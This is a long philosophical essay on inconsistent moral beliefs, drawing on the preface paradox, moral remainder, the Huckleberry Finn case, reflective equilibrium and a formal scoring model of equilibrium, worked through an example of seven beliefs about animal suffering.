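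The paradox excuses large inconsistent sets much more readily than small ones. If n beliefs are inconsistent, at most n − 1 of them are true, so their probabilities average at most (n − 1)/n. For the author's 101 beliefs, counting the preface, that is about 99%, which allows every one of them to be very likely. For s2 and s4 it is 50%, so she cannot reasonably be confident of both. A like-case inconsistency falls in between, because it involves three beliefs: the two verdicts, and the belief that the cases do not differ in any relevant way. Each could be two-thirds likely. A person could therefore reasonably think each of the three more likely than not while knowing that one is false. (This assumes that moral claims can be more or less likely to be true, which some philosophers deny.)

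### Conflicts that leave a remainder

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. When someone finds that two of her factual beliefs conflict and decides that one is true, she normally stops believing the other. But a desire can persist after she decides not to act on it, and Williams thought a duty can too. The woman who feeds her neighbour caged eggs may be right to do so and still regret what happened to the hens. Philosophers call what persists a moral remainder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he argued elsewhere that rationality requires people to believe that conflicts between beliefs can ultimately be eliminated, but does not require them to believe this of ethical conflicts.

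How much her regret proves is debatable. Fives (2024) argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that other reasons have defeated. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) allows that a person who does the right thing may owe someone an apology, but denies that owing one means she did wrong. If so, she could feel regret and owe an apology even if there was only one thing she ought to have done.

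Ruth Marcus holds that rules are consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world, which allows for conflicts that further thought cannot remove. Greenspan (1983) discusses a doctor with two patients who need her equally. On Marcus's view, the doctor ought to save each patient but cannot save both, and her problem is not uncertainty about which one to save. Critics might reply that choosing among equally needy people is a dilemma only if they have a particular claim on one's help, but a doctor's patients plausibly do have one. If so, a colleague could tell her whom to treat first, but would be mistaken to tell her that she owed the other patient nothing.

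To allow for such cases, Williams rejected the principle that someone with a duty to do A and a duty to do B has a duty to do both. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's account of moral conflict but considers this solution too crude, because it blocks harmless inferences along with the troublesome ones. For example, a woman who ought to feed her neighbour and ought to feed her own children normally ought to do both.

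None of this excuses continuing to believe both s2 and s4. But an outsider could easily mistake a conflict of duties for an inconsistency. If, to make her beliefs look more consistent, he persuades the woman that she has no duty to the hens, she may give up a true belief.

Marino makes a similar case about values. People care about honesty, loyalty, liberty and the common good, and she does not think these reduce to a single value or that conflicts between them show bad reasoning. Someone who values honesty most may refuse to lie to protect a friend, while someone who values loyalty most may agree to, and both can be coherent. Marino asks them to make principled compromises and to be case consistent. In *Moral Coherence and Principle Pluralism* (2014), she argues that the usual tests of coherence also require a person's principles to form a system, which biases the tests against anyone who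 accepts several basic principles.

Marino may tolerate too much inconsistency. According to *Moral Reasoning in a Pluralistic World*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of her 2015 book of the same name, Marino would allow a parent to believe both that she should provide equally for all children and that she should provide more for her own. Marino thinks the parent can simply give one principle priority. The reviewer finds it hard to understand what that would mean when the principles require opposite things. The doubt seems fair, because a parent who always puts her own children first has abandoned, or at least qualified, the principle of equal provision.

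Some philosophers object to inner conflict even when no beliefs are inconsistent. *In Praise of Ambivalence* describes a tradition going back to Plato and Augustine that sees ambivalence as a failure of agency, because ambivalent people cannot make up their minds, cannot fully affirm their choices and tend to defeat their own purposes. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, reply that unresolved inconsistent desires are sometimes appropriate. That seems right about desires, because they are not true or false. A person can want cheap eggs and also want the hens to live better without being mistaken about anything.

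### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps his friend Jim run away from Miss Watson, who owns Jim as a slave. As their raft nears the place where Jim will be free, Huck begins to feel guilty, because Miss Watson has never harmed him and Jim is now talking of stealing his own children from another owner. Huck decides to turn him in and feels "light as a feather". But as he paddles off to do it, Jim calls him the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck says white, and believes he has done wrong.

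Bennett points out that all the reasons Huck can give are reasons for turning Jim in. Against them Huck has only sympathy, which Bennett treats as a feeling and not a judgment about what to do. If that is right, Huck's moral beliefs may be entirely consistent, and an outsider looking for contradictions among them would find nothing to correct. Huck is saved by a conflict between his beliefs and his sympathy. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) sums up this view as saying that the victory of sympathy may be good but is also a victory of irrationality over reason.

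Other readers think Huck's loyalty to Jim is already a moral commitment, though he cannot put it into words. Twain described the episode as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". On this reading, Huck has inconsistent commitments and acts on the better one.

If Huck had taken the matter to an authority, the result would have been disastrous. In the Missouri where he grew up, people regarded slaves as ordinary property, and a minister or judge would very probably have told him to give Jim up. That would have settled the conflict and, judging by how Huck felt when he first decided to give Jim up, it would have been a relief. But feeling relieved that a conflict is over is no evidence of having resolved it correctly.

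Bennett thinks people should sometimes act against their sympathies. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor should hand the child over anyway. He also does not admire Huck's solution, which is to give up on morality and do "whichever come handiest at the time", because principles help people to behave decently when they feel mean or depressed. Huck fails to see that he could keep some principles and revise others in the light of what he feels. Bennett's example of someone who did this is the poet Wilfred Owen, whose experience of the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a virtual pacifist. In one poem Owen describes a man dying in a gas attack and calls it a lie that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country.

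### The coherent fanatic

A person's feelings cannot correct her principles if she has already adjusted them to fit those principles. Bennett's example is the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who argued that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime. Edwards reasoned that God is infinitely excellent, so any crime against him is infinitely bad and sinners deserve to suffer for ever. Pity might have made Edwards doubt this, but he held that the saints in heaven will not pity the damned, because they will know that God does not. Bennett suspects that someone who believes pity can be adjusted to an authority's dictates never felt much of it. He considers Edwards's morality worse than Heinrich Himmler's. Himmler ran the Nazi death camps, but Bennett thinks he did feel sympathy and overrode it.

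Marino accepts that a morally abhorrent set of beliefs can be coherent. She writes that defenders of slavery in the American South may have been consistent, and that the proper criticism is that they were profoundly wrong about justice. The reviewer of her book considers this a weakness, because it leaves nothing to say to a committed racist who is case consistent. Critics of reflective equilibrium similarly complain that it only reshuffles a person's prejudices. The reviewer adds that someone could insist that lying on a Tuesday is different from lying on a Wednesday, provided she applied the distinction consistently. Marino replies that every account of coherence has to assume something about which differences matter, and that in practice people have to argue for the distinctions they draw. The reviewer thinks a more systematic theory would do better, because the belief about Tuesdays would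 fit badly with the person's other beliefs. That is probably true, but Edwards could have met a demand for system, because his conclusion followed from his principles.

Coherence can also make a fanatic worse. Suppose Ava believes she ought to extinguish all human life, but also believes it would be wrong to kill her sister. These beliefs conflict, and the one about her sister is better. If someone urged her to be consistent and did not care how, she might give up the belief about her sister.

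### When a conflict can stay open

An outsider therefore can't justify pressing a person to resolve an inconsistency merely by showing that it exists. The person can reasonably answer that she knows s2 and s4 conflict, is no longer sure of either, and wants more time to think. She does have to become less sure, since the two can't both be more likely than not. But she doesn't have to decide by a certain date, and if she waits, she may learn something that gives her a good reason to change her mind.

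Waiting is harder to defend when a decision is due. Suppose she runs a school canteen and has to sign an egg contract on Friday. She has to choose a supplier by then, but she doesn't have to decide whether s2 or s4 is true. If s4 is true, buying caged eggs would be wrong, whereas if s2 is true, avoiding them would only cost the school some money. So she could reasonably avoid them this year and keep thinking. She could also let the head teacher decide, and follow that decision without changing her beliefs about hens.

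Delay can also be unfair to other people. A teacher who punishes one pupil for being late but excuses another, and can't name a difference between them, should not spend a term thinking it over while the first pupil sits in detention. Some people also leave a conflict open because it suits them. If the canteen manager cites s2 whenever she wants an omelette and s4 whenever her neighbour wants one, her friends have good reason to press her to choose.

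## Reflective equilibrium as a way to restore consistency

Someone who can't keep both s2 and s4 needs a way to choose between them. The method moral philosophers use most is reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgments about cases until they fit each other. The term also refers to the state she reaches when she succeeds.

### From Goodman to Daniels

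The idea appeared in print in logic before it did in ethics. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what justifies the rules of inference. He answered that a rule is justified if it fits the inferences people accept, and an inference is justified if it fits the rules. When the two clash, people amend whichever they are more willing to give up. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circle harmless.

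Rawls was working on something similar for ethics. Schmidt (2024), in *Defining the method of reflective equilibrium*, traces the method to Rawls's 1950 dissertation and a 1951 paper, and thinks that several philosophers probably had the idea independently. In the 1951 paper, Rawls started from the judgments of "competent judges" about particular cases. As Baderin (2017) notes in *Reflective equilibrium: individual or public?*, he left out any judgment that a person had reached by consciously applying a principle, because that judgment could not test the principle.

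Rawls named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he imagines people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own talents or social position. If the principles they would choose conflict with a firm conviction, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, he is prepared to change either the description of the choice or the conviction. He distinguished two versions of the method. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit the judgments she already has, changing those judgments only slightly. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them, and may change her judgments a great deal.

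Norman Daniels (1979) developed the wide version into a general way of choosing between moral theories. He added background theories, for example about what a person is or how societies work. Kauppinen and Hirvelä's handbook chapter *Reflective Equilibrium* (2022) gives the example of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that the boundaries between persons are not very deep. Someone who agrees with him has a reason to accept principles that allow one person's gain to make up for another's loss, regardless of how well those principles match her judgments about cases.

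### The method applied to the seven beliefs

The person with the seven beliefs about animals begins by writing them down. Rawls would then have her keep only her considered judgments, setting aside any beliefs she formed while upset or badly informed, any she stands to gain from, and any she feels unsure about.

Critics have objected most to leaving out unsure judgments. Knight (2006) gives roughly this example in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*. Two principles disagree about ten cases. A person agrees with the first principle in nine of them, though without much confidence, and with the second in the tenth, very confidently. If she discards the nine unsure judgments, the second principle looks better, although it fits rather badly with most of what she thinks. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues against selecting judgments in advance at all, since she can deal with distorted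 ones better during the adjustment.

So she can keep all seven beliefs for now and look for a principle. Two of her own beliefs are candidates, and she can compare each with the other five.

| Her other beliefs | s1: it is wrong to make animals suffer for enjoyment | s2: it is not wrong for food, but wrong for sport |
|---|---|---|
| s3: fox farming for fashion fur is wrong | Implied | Left open |
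| s4: buying caged eggs for their taste is wrong | Implied | Contradicted |
| s5: bullfighting is wrong | Implied | Implied |
| s6: buying factory-farmed pork for its taste is permissible | Contradicted | Implied |
| s7: making animals suffer to feed the hungry is permissible | Left open | Implied |

The score is even, but it would not have been if she had filtered her judgments first. She eats pork, so she stands to gain from s6. If she had dropped s6 for that reason, nothing on the list would count against s1 except s2 itself. But if she had formed s4 in distress after a film about hens, she might have dropped s4, and then s2 would have had the advantage. Filtering sounds like a routine preliminary step, yet it could have decided the matter before she had compared any principles.

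She could remove the misfit between s1 and s6 by adding "unless the animals are pigs" to s1, but that would make s1 a worse principle. In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) argue that a person's principles should have the virtues of a good theory, such as simplicity and wide scope. Otherwise she could reach equilibrium at once by calling any consistent selection of her beliefs a theory. They also argue that she may not pick a theory she likes and rewrite all her judgments to match, because at some point she would have changed the subject, for example by adopting a theory of promises on which promises have no force at all.

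To break the tie, she has to widen the test. She can ask why, according to s2, the pleasure of eating excuses making animals suffer but the pleasure of watching a bullfight does not. The obvious answer is that people need food, which supports s7 but doesn't justify the eggs or pork she buys for their taste. She can also look at rival theories, such as a utilitarian one that weighs the animals' suffering against everyone's benefit, or the old view that animals have no moral standing, which would permit bullfighting too. And she can ask where her judgments came from. People who ate beef in the experiments came to see animals as less deserving of concern, which gives her some reason to distrust s6.

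Daniels put a condition on this use of background theories, which he called the independence constraint. Suppose she defends s6 by saying that pigs feel very little (setting aside the stipulation that they suffer), but believes this only because she is sure that eating pork is all right. Then the theory about pigs gives s6 no further support. To do so, it would have to rest on something else, such as research on pigs.

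If these considerations persuade her, she will keep s1 and give up s2 and s6. Her five remaining beliefs are consistent, and the part of s2 about sport still follows from s1. Somebody else might start from the same list and give up s1 and s4 instead.

### What the method is for

Descriptions of the method vary so much that critics have called it empty. Peter Singer complained that if the wide version takes in every relevant argument, there is no alternative to it. Schmidt answers this kind of charge with a minimal definition, which has four conditions. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium: conception, formalization, application*, summarise them:

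- She starts from her current beliefs and from the theories she considers relevant.
- She is prepared to revise any belief.
- She takes as much into account as she can, and considers her beliefs as a whole.
- She looks for the most plausible system of beliefs, within the limits of her time and resources.

The conditions do not require a person to filter for considered judgments, though Schmidt allows that she may have good reason to do so in some inquiries. The definition does exclude the many people who derive their morality from one truth that they refuse to question.

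The philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguished two purposes of reflective equilibrium, as Eggleston (2010) explains in *Practical Equilibrium*. One is to describe the conception of morality that a person or group holds. The other, which Scanlon considers primary, is to decide what to believe. Rawls sometimes wrote as if its only purpose were description, and said in 1974 that a moral theorist could set aside the question of truth.

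A psychologist with enough of her answers could produce the description for her, but even a perfect description would not settle what she should believe. Rawls wrote that "moral philosophy is Socratic", meaning that people may want to change their judgments when they learn which principles lie behind them. Someone who discovers that s2 accounts for everything she has ever bought may be dismayed and drop s2 for that reason.

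### Prejudice and where to start

Singer objected in 1974 that the method is subjectivist, because people who start from different convictions may end up with different principles. Beisbart and Brun reply that justified beliefs need not be true. On most accounts of justification, two people with different evidence can both be justified even if one of them is wrong. Scanlon adds that nobody has to accept another person's conclusions just because she reached them conscientiously. One can look for the point where their reasoning diverged and ask who chose better there. That seems a fair answer to the charge of subjectivism, but it doesn't guarantee that people will agree.

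Singer's deeper worry was that moral intuitions may come from "discarded religious systems" or from customs that once helped a group survive. He suggested forgetting particular judgments and starting again from principles that are as nearly self-evident as possible. Kauppinen and Hirvelä think this is more dangerous than what it replaces, because abstract principles can also lead to abhorrent conclusions, and the person would have no particular judgments left to check them against. Jonathan Edwards's argument for everlasting punishment is an example of principles leading to such a conclusion.

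Their reply works less well against the experiments on the effects of order and wording. Defenders say that a person who learns about these effects can allow for them when she reflects. Kauppinen and Hirvelä concede that people who have never heard of them will go on trusting distorted judgments. Even knowledge may not help much, since philosophers who knew the trolley problem well were as sensitive to order as anyone else.

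The best-known complaint is Richard Brandt's 1985 remark that the method "seems to amount to no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". This is a good objection to narrow equilibrium, because if only a conflict can prompt a revision, a bigot with consistent views has nothing to revise. In wide equilibrium, she can also find that her view depends on a false theory or that a rival explains more. Michael DePaul goes further and allows a person to abandon most of what she first believed, as someone might after reading Marx or Nietzsche. Knight would require people to seek out experiences that offset their upbringing. He suggests that a white middle-class man might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women. By the same reasoning, the buyer of pork might visit a pig farm.

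These additions make the method much less conservative, but they depend on the person being moved by what she sees, and Edwards probably would not have been moved.

### Coherence and truth

Brandt also asked why one coherent set of fictions should be better than another. Beisbart and Brun agree that coherence cannot justify beliefs that have nothing else in their favour. They hold that at least some of a person's final commitments must be credible independently of how well they fit together, and that coherence then adds to that credibility.

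A comparison with witnesses shows how coherence could make judgments more credible. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and each witness is right 60% of the time. If two witnesses agree, and neither has influenced the other, the chance that they are right is 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 69%. If ten agree, it is about 98%. But if each witness is right only half the time, that chance stays at 50% however many agree. Agreement also adds nothing if the witnesses copied from one another. One person's moral judgments come from the same upbringing and temperament, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers. Beisbart and Brun leave open how much independent credibility judgments need, and assume that coherence can make up the rest.

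Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) argue that reaching reflective equilibrium is not enough to make a belief reasonable. They imagine someone who starts with the considered judgment that people are morally required to occasionally kill at random. If she used the method faultlessly and still believed this, it would be odd to call her belief justified. Yuri Cath replies that this judgment would survive only if most of her other beliefs were also badly wrong, and that she might then be mistaken without being unreasonable. His reply suggests that such cases are rarer, but it doesn't show that her belief is any more likely to be true.

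Some defenders therefore give the method a different aim. Beisbart and Brun connect it with understanding a subject rather than with knowledge. Kauppinen and Hirvelä doubt that it always yields justified beliefs, but suggest that it is the best available way to reach moral understanding. Someone can know that bombing innocent civilians is wrong although her principles imply otherwise, but she can't explain why it is wrong or say what would have to be different for it to be permissible. The person who has settled on s1 can explain that buying caged eggs is wrong because hens suffer for the sake of a taste, and that it would be permissible if the hens didn't suffer or if someone were starving.

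This seems the most defensible version, but it gives up a lot, because she originally wanted to know which of s2 and s4 was false. Understanding how her beliefs fit together would help her explain and apply whichever one she keeps, but that belief may still be the false one.

### Help from other people

Taken literally, the method is too much work for anyone. Rawls wanted people to consider every principle they might plausibly adopt and all the relevant arguments, and doubted that anybody could finish. Even checking for consistency becomes unmanageable as beliefs are added. Seven beliefs can be kept or dropped in 128 combinations, and fifty in more than a quadrillion. Defenders usually reply that equilibrium is an ideal, which people can approach by making a few changes at a time. Beisbart and Brun accept this but admit that philosophers have hardly worked out what counts as getting closer.

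Other people can help by thinking of cases she has overlooked, proposing theories, and raising objections she would rather not hear. Rawls wrote that in his book the opinions of others served "only to clear our own heads". The political philosopher David Miller gives those opinions more weight. He doubts that a person can tell by introspection whether her judgment is a considered one, and thinks she should find out whether others share it and, if not, why.

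A few philosophers have wanted to involve the public in the method itself. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who work with them, and revised their theory of disadvantage in response. Baderin finds this too ambitious, because the public often has no principles on the questions philosophers ask, and where it does, those principles may conflict with its judgments about cases. In one study, people denied in general terms that anyone deserves extra rewards for talents they are lucky to have, but granted such rewards when they read about particular talented people. She also points out that Wolff and de-Shalit mostly fitted the answers into categories they already had, though they added one item, the ability to communicate in the local language.

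Baderin proposes that the public should supply judgments about cases, while the philosopher supplies the principles and makes the adjustments. Philosophers who already favour a principle may let it influence their judgment of every new case. Scientists avoid a similar problem by asking people who don't know an experiment's purpose to classify the observations. If the buyer of eggs has come to like s1, she might do well to ask a friend what he thinks about leather shoes before deciding for herself.

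The friend's answer would be good evidence of how the case looks to someone with no theory to protect. It is less clear that she should replace her own judgment with it, since she can revise her own verdict on leather shoes but not his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judgments and principles can't be adjusted to each other in the usual way if they belong to different people.

### Judgments that peers dispute

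Folke Tersman would give other people's disagreement a more formal role. According to Brun, Betz and Beisbart, *Seeking a reflective equilibrium in the face of disagreement* (Tersman 2024) proposes that if a person's peers dispute one of her judgments, it does not count as considered and she should not use it. Peers are people about as well placed to judge as she is. People who follow this rule would be less likely to end up with radically different views, which would help to answer Singer's complaint.

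Tersman acknowledges that setting aside disputed judgments leaves a person with less to help her choose between principles. In the animal example, people who seem equally sensible disagree about caged eggs and factory-farmed pork, so she would set aside s4 and s6. That leaves s3, s5 and s7, and neither s1 nor s2 contradicts any of them. She has removed the conflict, but also most of her evidence about which principle is better.

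Critics say that where people disagree about a great deal, it is hard to tell who is a peer. Tersman replies that such people still agree on some moral principles, and that there are ways to find out. His proposal also depends on the conciliatory view, that a person should move her beliefs towards those of peers who disagree with her. Justin (2025) defends that view in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, but says criticism of it has been so severe that someone has already written its "obituary". One worry is that people who adopt the view would have to suspend judgment on nearly every moral question, although Vavova (2014) argues in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* that this doesn't follow.

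A more practical danger is that people usually look for their peers nearby. If Huckleberry Finn had taken his neighbours as his peers, the rule would have removed his judgment that he should protect Jim and kept his judgment that he should turn him in. Jim would have disagreed with the neighbours, but his disagreement would have counted only if Huck had regarded him as a peer.

### Which steps she could hand over

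Most defenders of the method assume that the person makes the revisions herself. Scanlon calls the search for equilibrium "essentially a first-person enterprise", and Knight writes that the final decision can only be hers. Knight's reason is that the shared opinions of a society may rest on error, self-interest or brute strength, and that we should be able to use moral theory to criticise them. This is a good reason not to leave the decision to public opinion, but it applies less obviously to one well-chosen outsider, who might be more critical of those opinions than the person herself.

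DePaul described a conservative version of reflective equilibrium in which the strength of a person's initial commitments determines every change, so it hardly matters who does the revising. Once she has stated those commitments, he wrote, "perhaps a machine" could do the rest. He rejected this version because reflection can alter the commitments themselves. She might begin surer of one judgment than of another, then change her mind halfway through. An outsider working from her original list would then defend a judgment she had stopped believing.

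Schmidt's four conditions allow her to rely on someone else's word. Beisbart and Brun count testimony, like memory and perception, as a possible source of commitments, and would have her assess it with a theory of when it is reliable. So she could believe that a certain friend judges questions about animals better than she does, and give up s6 because he rejects it. But she would have to be as ready to revise her trust in him as any other belief. The conditions therefore exclude an arbitrator whose authority she refuses to reconsider.

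He cannot accept a principle or verdict for her, and it affects her equilibrium only if she comes to accept it. If she merely stops buying pork because he told her to, and still believes s6, her beliefs are as inconsistent as before. He also cannot know for her that her beliefs fit together, and on Kauppinen and Hirvelä's definition, the equilibrium is reflective only if she knows this. Even if he handed her a consistent list and she believed every item on it, she would still have to find out how the items fit together.

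## Why one set of beliefs can be made consistent in several ways

Logicians and philosophers have worked out procedures for repairing a person's inconsistent beliefs using only the beliefs themselves, but these procedures leave a lot for somebody to decide. An outsider following one would list the beliefs, work out which ones conflict, and compute the best way to make them fit. Because the outsider added no moral opinion of his own, the result would seem to be entirely the person's, even though it also depends on those decisions.

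### Three ways to keep five beliefs

Belief revision theory, the branch of logic that Gärdenfors helped to found, begins by asking which parts of an inconsistent set could survive together. A maximal consistent subset is a consistent selection of beliefs that would become inconsistent if the person put back any of the ones she left out. The seven beliefs about animals contain three contradictions (s1 with s2, s1 with s6, and s2 with s4), and they have three maximal consistent subsets:

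- s1, s3, s4, s5 and s7, which gives up s2 and s6. She condemns both the caged eggs and the pork.
- s2, s3, s5, s6 and s7, which gives up s1 and s4. She accepts both.
- s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7, which gives up s1 and s2. She condemns the eggs, accepts the pork, and has no principle that covers them.

Each subset keeps five beliefs and discards two, so she cannot choose between them by keeping as many beliefs as possible. She could be cautious and keep only the beliefs common to all three (s3, s5 and s7), but then she would no longer have an opinion about eggs or pork.

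To select one subset, the theory requires a ranking of her beliefs by how reluctantly she would give them up, which Gärdenfors calls their entrenchment. In a simple version, she goes down the ranking and keeps each belief that is consistent with those she has already kept. If s2 ranks first, she gives up s1 and s4. If s4 ranks first, she gives up s2, then keeps whichever of s1 and s6 ranks higher. Only four of her beliefs are involved in contradictions, and these can be ranked in 24 ways. Nine of the rankings lead to the first subset, nine to the second and six to the third.

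Once she has a ranking, making her beliefs consistent is a mechanical task. But many people probably have no settled ranking, and a ranking recorded by an outsider could be out of date a week later.

### Scoring an equilibrium

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) respond to the charge that reflective equilibrium is too vague by turning it into a procedure that a computer can carry out. Unlike the previous approach, theirs does not consider how firmly a person holds each belief. Their main example uses seven abstract sentences that imply and contradict one another in exactly the same pattern as the seven beliefs about animals.

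The model has a fixed pool of sentences on one topic, here s1 to s7 and their negations, and a fixed list of which sentences imply which others. As before, s1 implies s3, s4, s5 and not-s6, while s2 implies s5, s6, s7 and not-s4. The person's commitments all come from the pool. She cannot accept both a sentence and its negation, but she may hold less obvious contradictions, such as s2 and s4, and she need not have a view on every sentence. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the pool, which serve as its principles. Its content is everything that follows from them.

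Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, rate a combination of commitments and theory. N, the number of sentences not counting their negations, is 7 here.

- Account is how well the theory fits her commitments: A = 1 − (a/N)². The penalty a goes up by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each sentence that the theory settles but on which she has no view.
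- Systematicity is how much the theory covers with few principles: S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c the number of sentences in the theory's content. Any theory with a single principle scores 1, and an empty theory scores 0.
- Faithfulness is how much of her starting point survives: F = 1 − (f/N)², where f is the number of her original commitments that she has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

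The overall score is a weighted sum, Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F, whose three weights add up to 1. In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues used weights of 0.35 for account (A), 0.55 for systematicity (S) and 0.10 for faithfulness (F). Because of the squares, two departures carry four times the penalty of one. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, point out that the squaring has no stated rationale.

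The procedure starts from her initial commitments and alternates between two steps. First it holds her commitments fixed and finds the theory with the highest Z. Then it holds that theory fixed and finds the commitments with the highest Z. When several options tie for best, it keeps the current one if that is among them, and otherwise picks one at random. It stops when neither step changes anything, which always happens eventually because every change raises Z and there are only finitely many combinations.

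The procedure stops at a fixed point. This need not be a global optimum, a combination of theory and commitments with the highest Z, because the procedure never changes both at once. A global optimum is a full equilibrium if the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

### Giving up s2

Suppose she starts with s2, s3, s4 and s5. She sees nothing wrong with making animals suffer for food, but condemns fox farming, caged eggs and bullfighting, so s2 contradicts s4. The theory that scores highest has s1 as its only principle, which she did not start with but which implies three of her four commitments. She then brings her commitments into line with the theory by rejecting s2, accepting s1 and condemning factory-farmed pork, on which she had no opinion at first. She still has no view on s7, and the procedure stops.

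The table compares this result with some alternatives, using the same weights.

| Where she could end up | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle s1; she rejects s2 | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Principle s1; she still accepts s2 | 0.980 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 |
| Principle s2; she rejects s4 and drops s3 | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |
| Principles s2 and s3; she rejects s4 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |

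The scores are close, but only their order matters. In the first and last rows, she gives up exactly one of her original commitments, s2 in one case and s4 in the other, and the theory fits the rest perfectly. The scores differ only because the last row needs two principles. If systematicity had no weight, the two rows would tie. She therefore keeps her belief about caged eggs because one principle is more systematic than two, a reason unrelated to hens.

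No other set of three positive weights would make s2 the best option. A theory has to be consistent, so it cannot include both s2 and s4. She must therefore either give up an original commitment or keep one that her theory contradicts, and adopting s1 requires no more than that.

The weights do determine whether she becomes consistent at all. If account and faithfulness swap weights (to 0.10 and 0.35), the first two rows swap scores. She then adopts s1 as her principle and goes on believing s2. She still contradicts herself, but this state is stable in the model because departing from her starting point now counts against her more than a poor fit between her beliefs and her theory does.

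### A tie between eggs and pork

Suppose she starts with s3 to s7 and accepts neither s1 nor s2. These five commitments are the third of the consistent subsets above, so consistency doesn't require her to change any of them unless she thinks the eggs and the pork don't differ in any relevant way. The procedure revises them anyway, because no single principle covers all five. If she kept them as separate principles, she would score only 0.82.

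| Step | Principles | Her commitments | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a theory | s2, s3 | s3, s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.970 |
| Revise commitments | s2, s3 | not-s1, s2, s3, not-s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.987 |
| Revise the theory | s2 | no change | 0.991 |
| Revise commitments | s2 | not-s1, s2, not-s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.992 |

She ends up accepting the caged eggs. She also drops s3, her condemnation of fox farming, though nothing she accepts contradicts it. She drops it because her one remaining principle does not imply it, and she gains about 0.001 by doing so.

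The first step could have gone differently. The principles s1 and s7 together also score 0.970, and the computer chooses between the two pairs at random. If it picks s1 and s7, she ends with s1 as her only principle. She then condemns the pork and has no opinion on whether making animals suffer to feed the hungry is permissible. Both endings are full equilibria, and in each she has reversed one original commitment and dropped another, so they score the same:

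Z = 0.35 × 1 + 0.55 × 1 + 0.10 × (1 − (2/7)²) ≈ 0.992

The random choice comes before she has revised any beliefs. Anyone who watched only the later steps would see a series of improvements, each with a reason, whichever ending she reached.

Changing the weights cannot favour s1 over s2, because swapping s1 with s2, s3 with s7, and s4 with s6 leaves the pattern of implications unchanged. The weights do affect how much she gives up. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.20 for systematicity and 0.25 for faithfulness, she stops after the second step and goes on condemning fox farming. If systematicity has almost no weight, she can keep all five commitments and the tie disappears.

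Adding one more sentence can break the tie. Suppose she also believes that it is wrong to force-feed geese for the taste of foie gras, and that there is nothing wrong with boiling lobsters alive for the taste. (Assume that both make the animals suffer.) The first belief follows from s1 and contradicts s2, and the second does the reverse. If the outsider adds only the belief about geese to her list, the ending with s1 wins by 0.994 to 0.986. If he adds only the one about lobsters, the ending with s2 wins by the same margin. If he adds both, the tie returns. She believes every sentence on each of these lists.

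Changing the list of starting commitments can even reverse the result of the first example, where no choice of weights could keep s2. If she starts with s2 to s5 and the belief about lobsters, the ending with s1 and the ending with s2 tie at 0.994. The procedure happens to reach the one with s2, so she keeps s2 and gives up s4.

Which implications to include is also a choice. If an outsider added the implication "if s4, then not-s6", reasoning that hens and pigs are alike, her five consistent commitments would become inconsistent.

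Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that a real person is more committed to some beliefs than to others. They left these differences out to keep the model simple, and say they would be easy to add. If she were surer of s4 than of s6, that could break the tie in a way that seems much less arbitrary than a random choice. But the model would then need something like an entrenchment ranking, which has its own difficulties.

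### How often one starting point gives one result

A hand-built example with a symmetrical structure might make ties look more common than they are. Beisbart and colleagues ran the procedure from 500 random sets of commitments, using the same seven-sentence structure and the same weights. It reached a global optimum in 95% of runs, and 75% of those optima were full equilibria (about 71% of all runs). In another 500 runs, they used the starting points from their worked examples and varied the weights at random, and the two rates fell to 88% and 65%. So the procedure usually finds a combination that no other beats, but it may not be the only one, since both endings of the tie above would count as successes.

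Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, counted how many equilibria each set of starting commitments could lead to. He generated 13,000 random structures of seven sentences, gave each two random sets of starting commitments, and followed every branch wherever the procedure would have chosen at random. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium. Of those, 10,440 (77%) led to exactly one, and the other 23% led to several. These runs used weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues had used, the share that led to exactly one was 83%.

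Seven sentences are very few. Freivogel mentions that a detailed application of reflective equilibrium to the precautionary principle involved more than a hundred elements. He expects larger and messier problems to produce more ties, and sees little hope that people reflecting informally will do better than the model.

People with different starting points agreed much less often. Freivogel found 2,444 pairs of starting points on the same structure in which each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium. The two equilibria were the same in only 648 pairs (27%). The procedure still brought people closer together. Only 7% of the pairs of starting commitments he compared were compatible, meaning that someone could accept both sets without contradiction, but 31% of the pairs of results were compatible.

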